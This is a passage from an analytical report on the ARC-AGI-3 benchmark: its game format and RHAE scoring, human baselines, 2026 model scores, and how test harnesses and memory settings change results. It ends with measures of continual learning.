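The model with 76 million weights may be more important. Faisal reports that it scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. NVARC, the 2025 winner, scored 24.03%, even though it started from a pretrained language model about 50 times as large. The smaller model's score would be the best evidence so far that a system can learn fairly complex ARC rules from little preparation if its developers used few generated puzzles, but if they used millions, it would mainly show that a small network can retain what it learned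 from a great deal of practice.

Under Chollet's formula, CompressARC's 20% might count for more than GPT-6.2's 98.5% because CompressARC has so few priors, but nobody can calculate the priors of either system. Large models also have more capacity and use much more computing on each puzzle, so the table doesn't show that they succeed on ARC-AGI-2 only because of their knowledge. A fair comparison would have to match capacity and computing as well.

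### How the format measures up to the definition

ARC puzzles meet the requirement of limited data very well, since a solver must infer the rule from only a few example pairs. They only partly meet the requirement of novelty, because each hidden puzzle has its own rule, but the grids, colours and question format have stayed the same since 2019, and developers have had years to build systems for them.

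The format hardly tests how well a system works under limited time. Competition entries must finish within 12 hours, but they can divide that time among the puzzles as they like and don't have to submit any answer before the end. The solver also never has to decide what to investigate, because it receives all the evidence at once. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore describes the two tests as measures of "passive fluid intelligence".

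An ordinary ARC score doesn't measure how much a system improves with each demonstration, because it records only the final answer. A tester could measure this by showing a system one demonstration, then two, then three, and recording its accuracy each time. Suppose one system scores 10%, 35% and 60%, while another scores 55%, 58% and 60%. Both end at 60%, but the second system probably recognised many of the rules from the first demonstration. The tester would have to choose puzzles carefully, since one demonstration often leaves several rules possible, even for a perfect learner.

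The puzzles are independent, so a system can forget each one after answering it without penalty. A few researchers have still tried to build systems that carry over what they learn from one puzzle to the next. SOAR, a program-writing system by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, trains its language model on records of its own earlier searches and has reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. Another entrant, Eric Pang, built a library of reusable program parts. ARC's scoring gives no separate credit for such learning, and no later puzzle tests whether a system remembers an earlier rule or can abandon one that no longer holds.

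## Learning unfamiliar games without instructions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small video games. Players get no demonstrations, rules or stated goal, so they have to gather their own evidence by playing. Each game has several levels, and the later ones build on the earlier ones, so a system that forgets a rule as soon as it has used it will do badly, though it could still do well on the grid puzzles.

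### What the player sees and does

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. After every move, the player receives a new grid, or a short series of grids when something slides across the screen. People see the grid as a picture, while models receive it as text. Each game allows some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell.

Models get a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nothing explains what winning involves, and the only sure sign of success is that the level ends. The designers avoid letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They identify each game by a four-character code and keep its longer name secret because the name might reveal the goal.

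In the public game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The container's orientation determines which side gets painted, and the player has to reproduce a target in the top left corner. A newcomer to this game needs all four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests:

- Exploration means pressing keys to see what they do.
- Modelling means working out how the container's orientation affects the painting.
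- Goal-setting means guessing that the pattern in the corner is a target and not decoration.
- Planning and execution means choosing a sequence of turns and dips, and changing it if the result looks wrong.

The earlier ARC puzzles tested modelling but supplied the evidence and the goal. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't score the four abilities separately, so a failed level doesn't show which one was missing.

Every game should have at least six levels, and the public games have between six and ten. The first level is an easy tutorial that a player can sometimes win by luck. Random play should generally win no more than once in 10,000 tries, but the designers evidently relax this limit for tutorials, since random moves beat the first level of the public game ls20 once in 355 tries. Later levels become harder by combining mechanics, not just by getting bigger. In ar25, the player first has to understand mirrored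 movement, and on level 2 the mirror's axis can also move.

### How RHAE turns moves into a score

RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency) compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number a person takes. For level l, let h(l) be the human baseline and a(l) the system's count. The baseline is the median count among the people who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if there is an even number of them. The level score is

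S(l) = min(1.15, (h(l) / a(l))²)

and an unfinished level scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which each level's number is its weight, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. If the game has n levels and the system completes the first k,

E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S(1) + 2·S(2) + … + n·S(n)) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

The first fraction caps the game score, so a system cannot make up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very fast. The final score is the average of E over all games.

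Suppose a game has five levels and a system gets stuck on the fourth.

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 3.03 and the weights add up to 15, so the system gets 3.03/15, or about 20%. This is below the cap of 6/15, or 40%, so the cap doesn't change the score. It would if the system had played the first three levels in half the usual number of moves. Each of those levels would then score 1.15, for a total of 46%, and the cap would reduce that to 40%.

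The Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks a system that needs twice as many moves as a person should get much less than half the full score. As a result, systems that perform very differently can get similar scores. In a six-level game, a system that completes every level in twice the human number of moves gets 25%. A system that matches the human pace on the first three levels and fails the rest gets 6/21, or 29%.

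The Foundation's paper is inconsistent about the limit of 1.15. Its formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of 1.32, but its text caps a level's score at 115%. ARC Prize's scoring documentation matches the text, so the formula above applies the limit after squaring. The order can change a result. Suppose a system plays levels 1 to 4 of the example in half the baseline number of moves but needs 70 moves on level 5, where the baseline is 50. It scores 94% if the limit applies after squaring and 100% if it applies before.

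The same system could take 59 moves on level 5, nine more than the baseline, and still get 100%, because its surplus from the other levels would cover the shortfall. A perfect score therefore requires completing every level, but not matching the median human's efficiency on each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 100% slightly more strictly, as completing every level at or above that efficiency.

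The rules were stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best player on each level and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April. On at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest route before the player could know it, so the old baseline partly measured luck. Under the old limit, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not reach 100%, even by easily beating it on every other level. According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

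### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this figure combines the results of different people. At least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed all its levels, but this doesn't mean that most people can solve a typical game.

In the published results for the 25 public games, people solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and success varied widely by game. All ten players solved r11l, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35 and 2 of 12 solved sp80. Players got stuck at different points in the two hard games. The ten best players of bp35 all completed at least six of its nine levels, while five of the ten best players of sp80 completed no more than two of its six.

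Very hard games can also pass the rule of two solvers. If each of ten people has a 10% chance of solving a game, at least two will solve it about 26% of the time. The Foundation tested 414 candidate games and kept 135, so a few may have passed because the right people happened to try them. Most are probably easier than that, since 16 of the 25 public games had five or more solvers. But the public games are meant to be easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize has not published a similar table of solver counts for the private games.

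ARC Prize's accounts also differ on the number of participants. The Foundation's paper reports 486, the article released with the public data reports 458, and a later article gives a figure of about 500. The paper says that the researchers excluded some people who rushed through the games without much effort, which might explain part of the difference. It also says that exactly ten people tried each game, but in the public data the number ranges from 10 to 15, apart from one game with 54 attempts. These discrepancies don't affect the scores much, but they make the study harder to check.

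The choice of baseline matters more. The forum user momom2 objects that it includes only people who succeeded, and calls the claim about human solvability "basically p-hacking", meaning that the testers chose the measure to get the result they wanted. That's too harsh, because the Foundation states its rule openly and a test of learning needs games that somebody can learn. But the baseline does exclude people who failed. On the last level of bp35, it comes from the slower of only two people, and the other twelve don't affect it. A score of 100% therefore represents a typical successful player rather than a typical person.

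OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score because it makes OpenAI's models look better. But the estimate is plausible because 58% of attempts failed to complete the game. Other researchers can also check it against the published replays. Testers' average on the private games is probably lower.

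The human move counts may also be higher than necessary, because the testers' bonuses rewarded solving a game, not saving moves. OpenAI says that models aren't told how they are scored, so they had no strong incentive to save moves either. A machine that beats the baseline has used fewer moves than people who were mainly trying to finish.

### Scores from March to December 2026

The table lists scores on the semi-private games. All the models, except possibly Claude Opus 5, used the standard harness, in which they carry forward only the notes they save.

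| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

At launch in March 2026, the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored even lower than Opus 4.6, between 0.1% and 0.4%. Under the benchmark's level weights, a model that completes only the first level of a six-level game, at the human pace, gets 1/21, or 4.8%, for that game. If it did this in one game out of ten and failed completely in the others, its average would be about 0.5%. Scores this low therefore mean that the models were failing mostly at the tutorial levels.

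ARC Prize's list of results doesn't include the harness used for Claude Opus 5's score. It was probably the standard one, because ARC Prize didn't introduce its alternative, an adapter that preserves a model's earlier reasoning, until September. The two November scores come from Faisal. With the adapter, both models score at or near 100%.

Small improvements can't easily explain scores this far above 7.8% within a few months. The rise may come from better general reasoning or from training on similar games. The Foundation tries to discount preparation aimed at ARC-AGI-3 in its official scores by giving every model the same prompt and no tools, but this can't rule out such training.

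The 2026 competition used the other half of the private games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, entries run without internet access and teams must publish their code to receive a prize. No one won the $700,000 prize for a score of 100%, and it carries over to next year. Tufa Labs had also won a small trial competition in August 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its trial entry, StochasticGoose, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried those actions to search for a winning combination.

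Tufa Labs' 72.56% is not comparable to the scores in the table. The games are different, and an entrant may spend months building a system just for ARC-AGI-3, so more of the result may reflect the developers' preparation. But the competition games could not have leaked through a company's servers, and other researchers can run the published winner themselves.

### Why earlier models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines the reasoning of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark. The analysts reviewed 160 replays. They wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

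In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but never turned this into a rule it could use. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had detected the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it. In cn04, it found how to rotate and place a shape correctly, then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was the wrong goal.

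The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combinations of keys, as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. Models compared other games to Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban. A loose comparison can help a player get started, but the models used their moves to test rules from the familiar game. In Chollet's terms, their priors were large but wrong for the task. These priors slowed learning, an effect called negative transfer.

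Winning a level did not always help with the next one. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake did not matter. Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game. Because ka59 has seven levels, level 1 is worth at most 1/28, or 3.6%, of the game's score. Together, these figures imply a human baseline of about 28 moves for level 1, so on that level alone Opus 4.7 looked like a fairly efficient learner.

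A model could also score low despite learning some of a game's rules correctly. In ar25, Opus 4.7 understood the mirrored movement by its fourth move and completed level 1, yet it got only 0.15% for the game. If it completed no other level, it must have used more than four times the baseline number of moves on level 1. On level 2, it discovered at move 227 that the axis could be moved, but then began inventing rules about punching holes.

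According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into the wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 failed to compress them at all. In ar25, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept reconsidering what sort of game it was playing. This is a useful description of the examples, but ARC Prize doesn't report how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from a separate "analysis mode", because the model didn't return its reasoning in the official runs.

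The test harness may have caused some of the failures. OpenAI points out that it discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. By move 227 of ar25, a model no longer had access to most of what it had done, which may have led it to invent rules.

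### How Astra kept track of a game

GPT-6 Astra did much better in September. ARC Prize found that it described each game in a compact notation of its own, which may explain the improvement. In s5i5, a game with arms that the player can lengthen and shorten, one note begins `L8: hub q2 (8↓)`, which records the level and how far a part has rotated. A plan in the same game reads `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are the colours of the arms. Astra also listed the cell to click for each control, as in `rotate=(49,18)`. In another game, wa30, it recorded the turn number, the player's position, which way the player faced and what the player was carrying.

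Opus 4.7 detected that a key rotated a container but made little use of this. Astra turned such facts into named operations with predictable results, which let it plan several moves ahead. Brief notes are particularly valuable in the standard harness, where little else carries over from one move to the next. ARC Prize has seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's more precise.

The notes are good evidence of in-context learning, since a model could normally learn which cell controls which arm only by playing that game. The style of writing presumably came from training, much of it on computer code. But s5i5 and wa30 are both public games, and ARC Prize had published complete human replays of them months earlier. Astra may have been trained on those replays, so its scores on the semi-private games are stronger evidence that it can learn a new game.

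In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, welcomes the notes as support for his view that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Before launch, ARC Prize expected that machines able to solve a game would still need far more moves than people. This was true of brute-force programs but not of the leading models, which usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game and get stuck if they don't. Counting moves therefore distinguishes the best models less than ARC Prize had hoped, and most of the difference between them comes from how many levels each one completes. Move counts are still useful for detecting when a high completion rate could have come from blind search.

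### Why a perfect score would not settle the question

ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI. It said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, and repeated this in September when Astra came close to one with the adapter. This is compatible with its position in the spring, when it presented the gap between people and machines as proof that AGI did not yet exist. If AGI means learning any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person, failure at simple games is enough to show that a system falls short, but success is not enough to show that it is AGI because the games cover only a small part of what people can learn.

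ARC Prize gives two main reasons for caution, apart from the narrow format. One is that the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A player who has seen a key rotate a container once can rely on it, whereas a shopkeeper who sells less the day after raising a price can't be sure the price was the cause, because the weather might have kept customers away. Learning under that kind of uncertainty takes repeated trials and some judgment about how much evidence is enough, neither of which ARC-AGI-3 requires.

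The games are also closed-ended. The designers gave each level one winning condition, and "goal-setting" means discovering that condition. This is harder than following instructions, but it differs from deciding what is worth doing when nobody has set a goal. Wang's definition doesn't require a system to invent its own goals, so this objection applies more to ARC Prize's broader idea of AGI than to a claim of adaptation.

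By Wang's definition, ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing intelligence than the earlier puzzles did. The system has to act to get information, it wastes moves when its theory is wrong, and what it learns on one level should help on the next. But RHAE combines the moves used to explore a level with those used to solve it, and it doesn't measure how the system would have done without the earlier levels. A tester could measure this by starting some runs at level 4. If a system needed 90 moves there without preparation and 45 after playing levels 1 to 3, the difference would show how much those levels had helped. If it needed 45 both times, it would have gained nothing from them, even though its RHAE score might be excellent.

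The games also seldom require a player to abandon a belief that was true earlier, because new mechanics add to the old ones. Players do have to revise beliefs that were mistaken from the start, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in ka59. The test gives no credit for improving from one game to the next.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027 and wants it to test invention through tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design. Either subject would need a new way of scoring. RHAE relies on each level having a definite end that some people have already reached, and an invention that nobody has made yet has no such baseline.

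## Deciding what counts as the system under test

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in one harness and 98.6% in another, with the same weights, games and reasoning effort. Anyone measuring how well Astra learns has to decide whether "Astra" means the model alone or the model plus the software that manages its memory.

### What a model keeps between moves

A language model's weights don't change during a game, so at each move the model has only what it learned in training and the text the harness sends. After each move, the first ARC-AGI-3 harness added the model's visible reply and the new screen to the record of the game but discarded the private reasoning behind the reply. Later, it also dropped the oldest messages.

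At launch, ARC Prize Foundation told models in its prompt that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn, but not that their reasoning would be dropped. Suppose a model playing cd82 works out which side of the container gets painted, then replies with only a key press. On the next move it sees the key press and the screens, but it has to work out the rule again. After a few dozen more screens, it can no longer see the ones that showed the rule.

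Such a loss matters less if the player can get the information back. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this with short invented tasks. A model saw a fact, worked through routine steps, and then had to pick that fact from ten options. With its full history, OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped old turns, the model was still right in all 200 if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 if it couldn't, slightly worse than guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 was also right in all 200 when it could look the fact up, but in none when it couldn't, because it refused to guess.

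In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a player can often press a key again to see what it does, so a model that forgets may need extra moves but still finish the level. But RHAE penalises those extra moves heavily. If a person needs 20 moves and a model needs 30 because it uses 10 to rediscover what it has forgotten, the model's score for the level falls from 100% to 44%.

### What OpenAI changed

In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol through its own API with two settings turned on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available on later moves. Compaction summarizes a conversation that has grown too long, whereas the official harness would have cut off the beginning. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI says the model also spent less time reasoning before each action, because it no longer had to interpret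 the game from scratch.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores come from different sets of games, and Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private set. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on one set and 7.8% on the other, so the comparison can't establish which model was better.

OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings. Lencevicius tried to separate their effects by running Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games while changing one part of the harness at a time. The first row below is close to ARC Prize's standard harness, and the last row is ARC Prize's provider adapter, which uses the memory features each company built for its own models.

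| Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3% |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Summarising old turns, without retaining any reasoning, closed 86% of the gap between the first row and the last. That suggests truncation caused much of the gap, but the numbers are uncertain. Each average comes from one counted run per game, and Lencevicius chose games where the adapter was already known to help. In one of those games, two runs in the standard harness scored 58% and 18%.

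### Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize's pairs of scores for Astra show how much the harness mattered at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
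| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

With reasoning effort set to "none" in the adapter, Astra scored 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. From low effort upward, the adapter's advantage shrinks at every step, probably because a model that reasons more can reconstruct more of what it has lost, or writes better notes. The first row also fits Lencevicius's result. If "none" means the model produces no private reasoning, it had no reasoning to retain, and compaction presumably accounts for most of the 61.5-point advantage. ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting once, so the drop from 35.2% to 17.5% between none and low may be chance.

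Readers can easily mix up the two conditions. ARC Prize's results summary page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without labeling the harness. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, Opus 5 at 30.16% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, but the GPT-6 figure is the adapter score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

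The choice of harness can change which model leads. On the summary page, GPT-6.2 scores 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%, but in the standard harness Fable 5.2 leads 81.2% to 70.3%.

### The dispute over a fair harness

ARC Prize Foundation argues for a minimal interface because a developer who knows the format can write strategies into a harness and choose its tools to suit the games, raising the score without making the model better at anything else. The Foundation wants to measure the system's intelligence, not the designer's. It compares an official run to a person walking into the test centre for the first time, with no briefing and no outside tools. A shared interface also lets it compare different companies' models under the same conditions.

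OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex run them that way. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the models in a way that few customers use them. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but its argument is sound. The Foundation's own comparison with people in a test centre supports it, because they remember what they were thinking one move ago.

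ARC Prize's best answer is that the standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model choose what to write down. Wang's requirements for a finite system include choosing what to keep, so a model that takes poor notes has a real weakness. But the harness deletes the oldest messages however useful they are, so the model doesn't fully control what is kept. Compaction is closer to what Wang has in mind, at least when the model writes the summary.

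The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. According to The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

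One difficulty with drawing the boundary at the company's interface is that the same technique would count as outside help one year and as part of the model the next. ARC Prize Foundation expects the best general ideas to move from outside harnesses into the models themselves, and says this already happened when research on prompting models to reason step by step led to OpenAI's o1.

### Does human cleverness get in?

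The Foundation's main evidence comes from an experiment in which it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. Duke University's harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35.

The results on tr87 and bp35 show that the same harness can help much more on one game than on another. They are too weak to support the Foundation's conclusion that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. Neither game was among the three used to build the harness, so the 97.1% was a success on an unseen game.

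*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Duke team, tested a coding agent across the whole public set with and without a complete log of its moves and the resulting screens, which it could search with code. The log added 18 points on average. The PRO-LONG prompt is about 30 lines long. The prompt for WorldModeler, a rival harness, is about 600 lines long and has instructions for the model to write and keep updating a simulator of the game. With GPT-5.5, WorldModeler scored 45.1% and PRO-LONG 41.2%. The harnesses differ in other ways too, but most of WorldModeler's score evidently didn't depend on its 600 lines of human advice.

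### Near-perfect scores on public games

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by the team behind the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, makes the boldest claim for a general-purpose harness. It says that Opus 5 completed every level with basic tools for searching files and running code, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. The post doesn't name the task set, but it mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, so the team almost certainly used that one.

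That makes the contrast misleading, because the official score comes from the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that a short testing window allowed a run only at high effort, not maximum. The harness is also less generic than the headline implies, since the published code loads tools named after PRO-LONG, which Fox and colleagues tested on these same games. The change of task set is hard to correct for, because ARC Prize Foundation's April paper calls the public games easier than the private ones, whereas ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones.

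NVIDIA reports a similar result more carefully. Its agent system AVO, first used to speed up software for graphics processors, completed all 183 public levels with Opus 5. NVIDIA states that the results are from the public set and that the difference from 30% doesn't measure AVO's contribution.

Both results are strong evidence that Opus 5 had the reasoning ability to solve such games. They are weaker evidence that it would adapt equally well to games that neither its trainers nor the harness's designers could have studied.

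### Where to draw the line

Wang's definition offers a way to sort the parts of a harness by where their content came from. Adaptation means using one's own experience, so whatever stores that experience belongs to the system. Wang built a memory into NARS, for example, and testing NARS with its memory switched off would be pointless. A strategy that people wrote for the tasks is not part of the system, because it contains their experience rather than the system's.

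| Part of the harness | Source of its content | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or summaries kept from earlier moves | The system's own play | Memory |
| A log that starts empty | The system's own play | Memory |
| Tools for running code | General software | Equipment, which the tester should declare |
| Advice to build a simulator of the game | People who know the format | Preparation |
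| Notes from its own earlier runs of a game | The system's own play | Experience, but no longer a first attempt |
| Notes from another model's runs | Another system's play | Preparation |

The last two rows are real cases. The software company Agno let agents replay the public games with notes from previous runs, and its runs that scored 100% used such notes. Agno also gave notes from GPT-5.6 to a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had completed 106 of the 183 levels when the run stopped. Replaying games with notes may show real learning if the tester also reports the earlier attempts. Giving one model's notes to another mostly shows that good notes help any model that reads them.

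A harness can also affect what the system experiences. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a model that gave the image editor GIMP a command that never finished. The model got no response, so it had nothing to learn from. In the paper's second harness, a time limit stopped stalled commands and returned an error, so the model could recover. A time limit counts as equipment because it contains no strategy for the task, but it can still determine the score.

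Testers should finalize the harness before anyone who helps build it sees the tasks, use it unchanged on every task, and report the score with and without it. A model can't attempt the tasks without some interface, so the score without the harness must come from a minimal interface that the testers describe.

Suppose a model scores 30% in the minimal interface and 55% in a harness that adds a log and written advice. From those two scores, a tester can't tell whether the extra 25 points came from the log or the advice. If the model scores 50% with the log alone, the log added 20 points and the advice another 5. Adding the advice first might give a different split, as Lencevicius's uneven steps suggest, so a careful tester would try both orders.

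Fixing the harness in advance is hard. Lencevicius registered his plan before the first paid run, but three runs ended early when the model reached its output limit before writing a summary. He raised the limit and repeated one of them. The new run scored 18%, compared with 71% for the old one, and substituting it raised retained reasoning's share of the gap from 35% to 57%. He reports both versions, which is the right way to handle a repair made after seeing results.

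ARC Prize's adapter satisfies most of the rule. Its features are general, it applies them to every game, and the full report lists the standard score next to the adapter's. OpenAI chose the two settings after studying failures on the public games, so the choice relied partly on knowledge of the tasks, but the settings contain no advice about how to play.

Other benchmarks suggest that ARC-AGI-3 is unusually sensitive to the harness. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), scores varied by 16.8 points across 12 models in one harness, but by only 4.9 to 7.2 points across harnesses for the same model. Even so, *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. If two models swap ranks between the minimal interface and the fuller harness, the tester can rank combinations of model and harness, but not the models alone.

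## Testing whether a system keeps learning across tasks

ARC scores don't measure learning that carries over from one puzzle or game to the next. To test whether learning lasts, a tester has to give a system a series of related tasks, let it keep whatever it stores, and check whether doing the earlier tasks improves its performance on the later ones. At some point the tester should also introduce what researchers call concept drift, a change in the environment that makes part of what the system learned false, as happened in SAIL-ON.

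### Measures from neural-network research

Researchers have studied catastrophic forgetting in neural networks since 1989. The usual test trains a network on several tasks in turn and examines it on all of them after each stage. Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after training on tasks 1 to i, b(j) the untrained network's score on task j, and T the number of tasks. Three averages summarise the results:

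Forward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ from j = 2 to T of [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)]

Backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ from j = 1 to T − 1 of [R(T, j) − R(j, j)]

Forgetting = 1/(T − 1) × Σ from j = 1 to T − 1 of [highest R(i, j) before the last stage − R(T, j)]

Forward transfer is how much training on earlier tasks improves a network's score on a task it hasn't trained on yet. Backward transfer is the change in an old task's score from the end of training on that task to the end of the whole sequence. Forgetting is the difference between a task's best earlier score and its final score.

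| Stage | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After training on A | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| After training on B | 90 | 85 | 40 |
| After training on C | 60 | 75 | 80 |

Scores rose by 20 points on task B and 30 on task C before the system trained on those tasks, so forward transfer averages 25. Task A's final score was 20 points lower than just after training on A, and task B's was 10 points lower than just after training on B, so backward transfer averages −15. Training on B had raised A's score to a peak of 90, from which it later fell 30 points. B's score fell 10 points from its own peak, so forgetting averages 20.

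These measures don't count how much experience each stage took. They also assume that the network learns nothing from being tested, which is true if its weights stay fixed during the test. An agent that keeps a record of everything it does will learn from the test too, so testers have to use a copy of the agent and then discard it.

### What a useful sequence needs

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) set three criteria for a task sequence. The sequence must leave headroom, meaning that systems start well below the best possible score and can't make up the difference from general training. Its problems must share a hidden structure that a system can discover. Earlier problems must produce observations, such as error messages, that help with later ones.

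Chaining together an existing benchmark usually fails these criteria. Asawa gave the example of a mathematics competition in an August talk, published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). Solving problem one does little to help with problem two, because the organisers chose the problems to be independent. The team therefore built six new sequences with 301 problems in all, and two or three experts in each field reviewed them. (A test of learning from long documents by Tencent and Fudan University, described on Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, has almost the same name but is unrelated.)

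| Domain | Length | What a system can learn | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 40 questions | Names and quirks of the tables | Correct answers after few queries |
| Software repair | 19 bugs in two projects | Layout and conventions of the code | Working fixes in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, even when silent | Overlap with the true channel map |
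| Disease forecasting | 20 datasets from five studies | Which factors predict survival | Estimates that beat the study's average |
| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed habits | Profit |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and effects of price | Accurate five-year forecasts |

In the database task, an agent answers questions about Amazon products without a description of the tables. One question asks how many verified purchases the electronics data contain. An agent new to the database has to discover that electronics is group "g2", that its reviews are in the table `g2_reviews`, and that the column `vrf` marks verified purchases. Other traps include prices stored in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those 15 queries used, and a wrong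 answer scores 0. An agent that remembers the tables needs one query and scores 14/15, or about 0.93, while an agent that needs three scores 0.8.

After question 20, the database changes. The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices but keeps the old one. The musical instruments data get a new attributes table, while the old one loses some rows and has "_legacy" added to its name. An agent that uses the old table name will get an error, but one that uses the old price column will get a plausible, outdated number and find out only when its answer is marked wrong. According to the paper, the agent must detect the migration, but Asawa said in his talk that the model is told about it. If so, the task tests whether a system can work out which of its beliefs are out of date, but not whether it notices a change unprompted.

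The domains don't all meet the criteria equally well. The two software projects are public, so models may have learned their layout in training. The disease task gives no score after each dataset, so a system has to learn by comparing the studies. Asawa and colleagues found the least learning on this task, and the missing feedback may be one reason.

### Separating learning from skill with gain

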